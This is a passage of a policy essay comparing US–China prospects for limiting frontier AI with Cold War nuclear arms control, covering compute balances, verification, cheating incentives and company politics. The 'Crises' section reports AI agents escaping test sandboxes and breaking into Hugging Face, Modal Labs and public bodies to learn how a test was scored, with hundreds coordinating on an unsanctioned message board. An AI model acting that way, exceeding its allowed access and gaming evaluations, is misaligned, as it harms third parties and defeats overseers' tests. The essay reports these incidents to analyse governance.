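| Electricity | China ahead | Soviet launchers in 1972, but much less useful alone |

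The parity of 1972 is the poorest match for the US–China balance in AI. Soviet launchers offset American warheads because each was dangerous on its own, whereas electricity does little for China's AI without the chips to use it. The balance of 1963 is a closer match, because the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. It signed the test ban anyway, partly because the ban did not limit arsenals. Unequal strength is therefore mainly an obstacle to limits on whatever one side has more of. In AI that is computing power, which is also the easiest thing to monitor.

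China also has less weakness to hide from inspectors than Khrushchev had, since two researchers could estimate Horinger's capacity from commercial photographs. But their estimate had a wide margin of error, which suggests that China still has some weakness to hide.

### Why either side may refuse a freeze

A freeze on chips would have the same problem as a freeze on warheads. With the United States ahead seven to one, a freeze would keep China that far behind, while an equal ceiling would require the United States to switch off most of its chips.

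Who gains from a freeze also depends on how the ratio would change without one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, estimates the American advantage under two policies. In one, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through large American cloud companies. In the other, his administration and Congress enforce strict controls on chips, smuggling and rental.

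| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China expands chipmaking quickly | 2030, if it expands slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised access | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

Suppose someone proposes a freeze that would keep the American lead at seven to one. An American official who expects the lead to grow to 17 to one by 2030 has a reason to refuse, and so does a Chinese official who expects it to shrink to three to one, even though their forecasts cannot both be right.

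Chinese officials may also worry about where arms control leads. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the superpowers took to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Croucher (2026) argues in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* that the United States must not lose its edge once AI starts building AI, and so should speed up. Parrack disputes this. He uses "pacing" to mean running AI research below its top speed, for instance by capping the computing power that companies devote to it, while they go on selling and using AI. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart but does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because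 not all research can run in parallel. Those figures fit a rule that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. By that rule, an American company that cut its research computing to twice its rival's would still work about 1.4 times as fast, and it could use the rest for safety and security.

If Parrack is right, the United States could slow down somewhat even without a treaty, and fear of China is a weak reason for refusing a mutual slowdown. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, likewise holds that people who expect pacing to hand China the race misread its capabilities. (The original missile gap was a false American belief, in the late 1950s, that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles.)

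Parrack raises two weak points in his own argument. First, China might pool its chips. If five American companies shared the nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project. Second, Chinese spies could erase much of the lead overnight by copying an American model. Parrack thinks the companies are not on course to stop a determined state from doing this, and he sees that as a reason to slow down, which would give them time to improve their security.

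### Throttling China into a deal

Salib and his co-author, Simon Goldstein, accept that China will reject permanent second place. In October 2026 they proposed that the United States be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual slowdown. Chips are the obvious thing to restrict, because China still depends on American ones.

Rhodium's estimates show how such a threat might work. Beijing will refuse to freeze the American advantage at seven to one if it expects the ratio to shrink to three to one, but the same freeze looks attractive if it expects strict controls to push the ratio to 17 to one. Strict controls lead to 17 to one only if Chinese chipmaking expands slowly, so the threat depends on Beijing doubting that its chip industry can expand quickly. If it does expand quickly, the ratio is five to one by 2030 even under strict controls, and China does better by waiting.

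It also depends on Washington's willingness to carry it out, and China can retaliate, as it has already done by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Under a deal that Trump and Xi endorsed in October 2025, China paused its most sweeping controls on these metals, and the United States withdrew a rule that would have extended its own export controls to more Chinese companies. That December, The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that fear of trade disruption was reshaping American chip policy. Washington imposed the November 2026 restrictions days before a summit, which shows that this fear has limits. Still, Rhodium considers a muddle between its two policies the most likely outcome, partly because officials worry about retaliation.

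A threat must also come with a credible promise to withdraw it if the other side gives way. Many supporters of chip controls want to keep them whatever China does. If Beijing expects that, it gains nothing by agreeing to slow down. Nixon could trade the Safeguard missile defense system for a limit on Soviet missiles because he was willing to give most of it up.

### Would China sign and cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg want that kind of permanent denial. In their July 2026 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, they argue that a treaty would bind only one side. American law would force American companies to obey it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They say China has treated trade agreements this way, taking the benefits and using its power to block enforcement. They also cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War,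 which the other parties knew about and failed to punish. In their view, a treaty would slow the United States, which is ahead, while China sped up.

Other sceptics doubt that China would even sign. A former State Department arms control expert, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says China has little willingness to make robust commitments on AI safety, let alone keep them.

Dodge and Hochberg want to deny China chips and chipmaking machines, and they think good policy could keep those controls effective for close to ten years. The best reply is that if the United States can track chips well enough to deny them to China, it can use the same information to check a limit on large training runs. If too many chips escape tracking for a treaty to work, denial will not work well either, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves complain that enforcement is leaky.

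Useful cheating would also need a lot of hardware. At the speeds assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy 100,000 H100s for 290 days. That many chips would exceed the estimated capacity of Horinger, which commercial satellites could see. This reply applies only to very large runs, because China could hide smaller ones. Forbidden research would be even harder to detect.

If the United States caught China cheating, it would still own most of the world's advanced chips and could return to full-speed training sooner than China could. A treaty that limited training but let both sides keep their chips would give China more reason to fear an American breakout than the United States would have to fear a Chinese one. China might ask for limits on the chips themselves, much as the Soviets wanted to ban the production of MIRVs after the Americans had nearly finished testing them.

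Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, reaches a conclusion similar to Dodge and Hochberg's from the opposite premise. He thinks China's AI industry is approaching parity, but he still considers an AI safety treaty unwise and nearly impossible to verify, because states can conceal or falsify software and training data. His objection is about detection, so it would hold whichever country was ahead, and it applies much more to limits on software than to limits on data centres.

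### A bigger prize for cheating

In the earlier model, restraint was worth 3 a round to each side, an open race 2, and undetected cheating 4. If undetected cheating is worth T instead of 4, restraint lasts only when

δ^k ≥ (T − 3) / (T − 2),

where δ is again the weight a government gives to the next round and k is the number of rounds before discovery. Raising T from 4 to 10 makes the right side 7/8. With discovery after one round, the smallest δ that sustains restraint rises from 0.5 to 0.875. With discovery after three rounds it rises from 0.79 to about 0.96.

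If a side that cheats keeps the prize forever, it is never punished. Cheating is then worth T / (1 − δ) and restraint is worth 3 / (1 − δ), so whenever T is more than 3, cheating is worth more than restraint at every value of δ.

A government does not have to be sure of winning for this to matter. Suppose the other side discovers cheating after one round, but there is a probability q that by then the cheat has won for good and will collect 10 in every later round. During the first round it collects 4, as before. Restraint then requires

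δ ≥ 1 / (2 − 8q).

At q = 0 this gives the original 0.5, and at q = 0.1 it gives 0.83. Once q reaches 0.125, even a government that cares about the future almost as much as the present will cheat. The payoffs are invented, but they show why a modest chance of permanent victory can do more damage to an agreement than a large temporary gain. Each government acts on its belief about q, whether or not that belief is true. Daley likewise expects his rule for declaring large training runs to appeal to both sides only if neither counts on a temporary lead becoming durable, since a leading side that did would give away its advantage by accepting the rule.

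### How long a lead lasts

The record so far gives little support to the idea of a permanent prize. American companies have been ahead since 2023, but Chinese ones have usually matched each advance within about seven months. Models that anyone can download have followed even faster, trailing the best closed models by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. In the MIRV version of the formal model, where losing a monopoly cost the leader a third of what a ban was worth, a seven-month lead justifies refusing a ban only if a government's δ is below about 0.3 a year. Few governments are that short-sighted about national security, though some may be when an election is near.

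Followers may find it harder to keep up in future. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how Chinese companies stayed close by using smuggled American chips, renting chips abroad and training their models on the outputs of American ones. In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved against all three practices. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the gap may reach nine months, longer than the average since 2023 but well short of the maximum.

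The best argument for a decisive prize rests on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. Rhodium explains that people disagree about whether this would give the first country to achieve it a decisive lead or would take effect gradually. In the first case, the past record could mislead. Suppose the leader reaches self-improvement seven months before the follower and then advances ten times as fast as before. When the follower gets there, it is still seven months behind on the calendar, but for a while the gap in ability equals 70 months, or almost six years, of progress at the old rate.

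Such a speed-up might not happen. If Parrack is right that 3.5 times the computing power makes research only 1.9 times as fast, a shortage of chips for experiments would hold back AI researchers as well as human ones. Theft could also end the lead at any time. Even a large lead in ability does not guarantee a lasting victory. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it neither stopped the Soviet Union from building its own nor gained control over Soviet policy.

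To win decisively against China, the United States would also have to overcome more than 600 Chinese nuclear warheads. Better AI might eventually help the United States find or intercept the missiles, but it would have to work reliably enough for a president to risk American cities. An economic victory is easier to imagine, but it would come more slowly, giving the loser time to respond. These obstacles don't rule out a decisive prize, but a government that refuses limits because it expects one is relying on a forecast.

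The two governments may not want the same prize. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that a shortage of resources and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. If so, Washington may believe in a single finishing line more strongly than Beijing does. China would then give up less under a limit on the most advanced models than its rank suggests, but it would also gain less from making the United States accept one.

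### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual vulnerability made nuclear limits easier because neither side expected to win. As Daley notes, an AI race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, suggested another basis in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a state that saw a rival nearing dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project, first with spies and cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. They expected this threat to deter each state from seeking dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

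The idea of deterrence by sabotage has some force, because large data centres are hard to hide and few computer systems are safe from a determined state. It would also explain how restraint could last without trust or a treaty. But the analogy with nuclear deterrence fails in important ways, because nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. A government must therefore judge from outside how close a secret project is to success. It could act too late to stop the rival from winning, or act on a false alarm and start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

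Sabotage would also probably delay a project rather than end it, since developers can keep copies of a model elsewhere. The attacker has to stop every project that might succeed. If the United States had five such projects, and China had an independent 80 percent chance of stopping each, its chance of stopping them all would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. China has fewer chips, and if it concentrated them in a few projects, it would be more vulnerable to sabotage than the United States.

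Vulnerability to sabotage is also easier to reduce than vulnerability to nuclear attack. The defences that the superpowers gave up under the ABM Treaty would not have worked well. American AI companies, by contrast, have good reasons to improve their security, and Parrack wants the government to help them. Measures that keep out Chinese spies would also keep out saboteurs. Washington seems very unlikely to agree to leave its laboratories open to attack for the sake of stability.

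The threat of sabotage is more useful as an argument for monitoring. Two governments that feared attacks on their data centres would both benefit from being able to show that they were not about to achieve dominance. Daley's rule on declaring training runs would help them do so.

### A danger to both sides

The risk of losing control of AI may give countries another reason for restraint. If an advanced AI system escaped human control, it could harm the country that built it as well as that country's rivals, so there might be no prize for winning the race.

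The model can include this danger. Suppose a country that races is certain to win 10 a round for ever if its system stays under control, but there is a probability x that the system escapes and that both countries get L a round instead. Restraint, at 3 a round, is better when

x > 7 / (10 − L).

If L is 0, restraint is the better choice only if x, the chance of losing control, exceeds 70 percent. If L is −100, because losing control would be far worse than losing the race, the threshold falls to about 6.4 percent. Two officials who agree about the military balance can therefore disagree about a treaty because they estimate x or L differently. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax sets x at zero, which leaves no expected loss to weigh against the prize for winning.

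It also matters whose system an official fears. Bessent, who argues that American companies must stay ahead to defend against dangerous Chinese models, treats the risk as coming mainly from China. A Chinese official could say the same about American models. Two governments that each trusted their own AI and feared the other's would both keep racing, even though each thought AI could escape control.

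American and Soviet leaders did not have this disagreement about nuclear war, because they had seen photographs of Hiroshima and measured their own tests. The evidence on AI is newer and less complete. Parrack lists cases from the summer of 2026 in which agents from OpenAI, one of the leading American AI companies, escaped from tests, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and entered the computer systems of Australian public bodies. The damage was small compared with a catastrophe, but it crossed borders.

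In this respect, loss of control resembles fallout more than nuclear attack. Fallout came from a country's own tests as well as its rival's, and it reached people who had no part in the competition. Concern about fallout helped lead the superpowers to move their tests underground, where they kept improving their weapons. Fear of AI escaping control could similarly lead governments to agree on how companies must contain their most dangerous tests while the race continues.

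## Crises, domestic politics and the companies that build AI

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They did it to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This and similar incidents were the closest AI had come to a shock like fallout or the Cuban Missile Crisis, both of which helped push Kennedy and Khrushchev towards the test ban. Promises, lawsuits and a channel for reporting incidents followed, but there was no binding limit.

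### The break-ins

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

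The direct victims were the organisations whose systems the agents entered, including the Australian public bodies on Parrack's list. The attacks also frightened people in the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its own training.

Governments mostly responded with inquiries and lawsuits. Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI in September. California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

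The White House chose self-regulation. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", among them outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. The accord refers only vaguely to future laws.

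### Why no limit followed

The Cuban Missile Crisis frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, who had the power to sign a treaty. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that the heads of AI companies were frightened by the break-ins, but that Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy".

The break-ins were also easier to remedy than fallout. Every large test in the atmosphere spread radioactive debris, so governments could end the fallout only by ending those tests. A company can respond to an escaped agent by isolating its next test properly and still go on building more powerful models. Fallout also landed on other countries, which gave them a grievance. None of the victims named above was Chinese, so Beijing had no such grievance.

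Kennedy's and Khrushchev's negotiators had a text ready in 1963, but in July 2026 the United States and China were not negotiating any limit that an alarming incident could have sped up. They had agreed in May to hold AI talks, before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have caused the dialogue, though it may have encouraged the incident channel. Yang (2026) writes in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that, by several accounts, the channel was at first only an open line between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng.

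Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, thinks Congress needs a bigger scare before it acts. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," he told the Associated Press. A worse incident might well produce American legislation, but its effect on relations with China is harder to predict. The U-2 incident of 1960 wrecked a treaty that was nearly finished, and an AI accident that looked like a Chinese attack could do similar damage.

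### Who asked for limits

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures in early August, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked for the means to slow AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026), a more cautious request than some of the coverage suggested.

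On 12 September Amodei went further and called for a slower pace. The four biggest American laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). His plan had three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

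On 30 November Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an outline for American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. One of the speed limits would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that that same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

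Even a modest rule like the waiting period could shrink the American lead over China. If a 90-day wait delayed each generation of American models by the full 90 days and Chinese companies did not wait, a seven-month lead would disappear in just over two generations. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Anthropic has already accepted a delay of this kind by putting off training its next model for six weeks.

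Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found in *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9 percent preferred speed. But it is much easier to support safety rules in a survey than to base a vote on them. Politicians most noticed a more local demand, for a moratorium on new data centres. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that this was becoming a mainstream position among Democrats by July 2026. Such a moratorium is close to the limit that China could most easily verify, but on its own it would bind only the United States.

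### The objections without China

Opponents of limits on AI often mention China, but that does not show how much their case depends on it. One test is to ask which of their objections would still apply if China had no AI industry.

| Objection | Who makes it | Would it stand without China? |
|---|---|---|
| The United States must stay ahead | Trump, Vance, Bessent | Not in this form |
| The warnings are a hoax or a panic | Trump, Sacks | Yes |
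| Rules favour large companies over small ones | Sacks | Yes |
| Joint slowdowns would create a cartel | Sacks | Yes |
| Product liability already disciplines companies | Sacks | Yes |
| A slowdown would hurt investors and growth | Many investors | Yes |
| A pause would let authoritarian states build AI first | Amodei | Only if another such state could |

Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science advisers, made most of his case without mentioning a race. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had no objection to a voluntary slowdown, but told the companies in September to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He had a point, because competitors who agree to restrict what they produce may well break that law. Without a waiver, each company has to decide alone whether to slow down, and the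 employees had written in their letter that competitive pressure meant none could risk doing so alone.

A law that applied to every developer would solve that problem without a cartel. When Amodei proposed one in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were using rules to keep out competitors. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance but businesses that build small custom models could not. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and all the revenue of one that earns $10 million. But Amodei's outline is for frontier models, and a threshold could exempt most small businesses. Small models that are themselves dangerous are a harder case, and VandeHei and Allen say safety advocates have long worried about them.

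Sacks would rather rely on product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. California's lawsuit suggests that courts can at least hear such claims. The European Union will also apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, so victims will not have to prove negligence. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it could pay, and a catastrophe might cost more than the company is worth.

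A great deal of money is also at stake. Axios reports that about 40 percent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a record third of the country's wealth is in the same shares. On those figures, a limit that cut their value by a tenth would make Americans about 3 percent poorer. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and described a path to more than $2 trillion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the industry when it called for rules, and he thinks companies in that position should not set the pace for everyone. Amodei partly agrees. He has written that AI companies are a source of danger because they control data centres, expertise and access to millions of users (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

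Congress has trouble passing laws on technology whether or not China is involved. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and its safeguards, but little came of it. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety has repeatedly stalled. When asked about AI legislation, the Republican senator Rick Scott pointed out that Congress had not balanced a budget. The states have done more, but even the lawmakers who wrote three state AI safety laws, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), called on the laboratories to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing AI development.

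Fear of China also limits what supporters of regulation ask for. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. This fear plausibly explains why the United States has not considered stopping, but it does not explain well why Congress had not required even risk assessments and outside audits by December 2026, since these would hardly slow anyone down. Congress can make all American companies follow the same rules, whereas no higher authority can enforce a bargain between rival states.

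### What Beijing wants

China's leaders have both promoted AI and warned about it. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for early-warning and emergency systems. Four months later his government set a target of more than 90 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Chinese developers already have to submit public chatbots for a security assessment, although much of that review concerns political content.

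Officials speak about military AI in the same two ways. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that weapons should stay under human control. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle". AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes both men. It also reports that China objects to using AI safety as a pretext for technological barriers, which would include American chip controls.

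This is an obstacle to Amodei's plan, which asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps those controls. Beijing may share his fear of losing control of AI and still refuse to slow down on these terms. Chinese companies and citizens have little freedom to lobby in public, so outsiders know much less about the arguments inside China than about those in Washington.

### Private owners

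American and Soviet leaders owned the weapons they negotiated over, but private companies build the leading AI models and sell them to civilians.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Whose support a limit needs | Leaders, armed forces and, in the US, two-thirds of the Senate | The same, with companies lobbying and supplying expertise |
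| Who bears the cost | Armed forces, weapons laboratories, contractors | Also investors, staff and customers |
| What a negotiator can trade | Missiles, test programmes, defence sites | Legal limits on companies, chips, access to markets |

Companies have no formal veto over a binding limit, because governments can bind them by law. Inspectors visit private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The main American chemical industry association supported the treaty, partly because countries outside it would face trade restrictions. Private ownership therefore does not rule out a binding limit, and companies may lobby for one if staying outside would cost them more.

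Private ownership changes what a president can offer. Nixon could trade away most of the Safeguard missile defence because it was a government programme, but Trump cannot trade away a company's model in the same way. He could offer China a law limiting what American companies train, but Congress would have to pass it, and the companies know far more than Congress about what it would cost.

The companies also make decisions that governments used to make. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules, since releasing a model may affect who can build weapons of mass destruction. Yang notes that Chinese models now handle most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many companies' models. Once a model is free to download, an agreement between two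 governments can no longer control everyone who uses it.

In one case a company wanted tighter limits than its government did. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that OpenAI and Google were said to be negotiating to do the work. In June 2026 Trump ordered departments to ensure that nobody could, without approval, disable or modify AI that American forces depend on, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Companies can refuse to supply the armed forces, but a refusal has little effect if a competitor takes on the work.

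Private interests influenced Cold War arms control too. In 1957 the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence told Eisenhower that with more testing they could develop bombs almost free of fallout, which made him less sure about a ban. Teller testified against the test ban treaty in 1963. In the Soviet Union, missile designers and manufacturers pressed for the SS-20. But millions of Americans now use AI at work or own shares in the companies that build it, and few had a comparable stake in warheads.

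### Scientists and unofficial talks

Unofficial contacts between experts helped spread ideas about arms control during the Cold War. The first Pugwash conference, held in Canada in 1957, brought together scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union. In July 1986 American scientists working with a private environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismographs near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The Soviet government had accepted foreign instruments on its territory more than a year before it signed the INF Treaty.

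American and Chinese experts have similar contacts on AI. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and its work helps inform official talks. In September 2026 two of its participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals:

- Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.
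- Jiang wants to forbid AI to decide independently to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and to protect energy, finance and healthcare.
- Jiang wants both countries to adopt one definition of "meaningful human control".
- Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents.

The first two would be binding limits if the governments put them into a treaty, though a rival could rarely tell whether a human or a machine had ordered a cyberattack. The shared definition would be easier to achieve and fix a defect. Two months later, Bessent described the understanding on military AI in three different ways in one interview.

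The hotline could be too slow. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has written that Chinese officials will not talk to Americans in a crisis until their top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. The experts fear incidents in which a government has only minutes to decide whether it is under attack. A hotline would help only if Beijing let junior officers answer it and say they were still investigating.

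Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China at least has an obvious office to consider them, the foreign ministry's arms control department, which also handles AI. The United States divides responsibility for AI among the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. During the Cold War it had a separate Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, though Nixon often ignored that agency. Unlike the AI experts, the Soviet scientists who doubted that Reagan's missile shield would work had a leader, Gorbachev, who was already looking for a way to agree.

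### Whether AI has had enough time

SALT I was signed in 1972, almost 20 years after the first American hydrogen explosion in 1952 and 18 years after the Bravo test of 1954. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made advanced AI familiar to the public, was four years old in November 2026. On this view, it is too early to blame rivalry or anything else for the lack of an AI treaty.

A rough calculation supports this. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the rivals signed the test ban 14 years later. Suppose they had a constant one-in-14 chance of agreeing on a first limit each year. The chance of reaching the end of the fourth year without one would then be

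(13/14)⁴ ≈ 0.74.

Even if an AI treaty were no harder to achieve than the test ban, four years without one would be unsurprising.

The Cold War treaties also depended on what governments did in the years before them, much of which they spent building better satellites, changing the military balance and negotiating. When both superpowers wanted an agreement, they could move quickly. The ABM Treaty was signed less than five years after the United States announced that it would deploy a missile defence. Waiting could also destroy the chance of an agreement, as it did with a ban on MIRVs.

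AI leaves much less time for delay. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Better training methods could also undermine a fixed limit on computation within about four years.

In 1958, four years after the Bravo test, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, the United States and China had not opened negotiations on any binding limit on AI. Lack of time is therefore a better explanation for why there is no treaty than for why negotiations have not begun.
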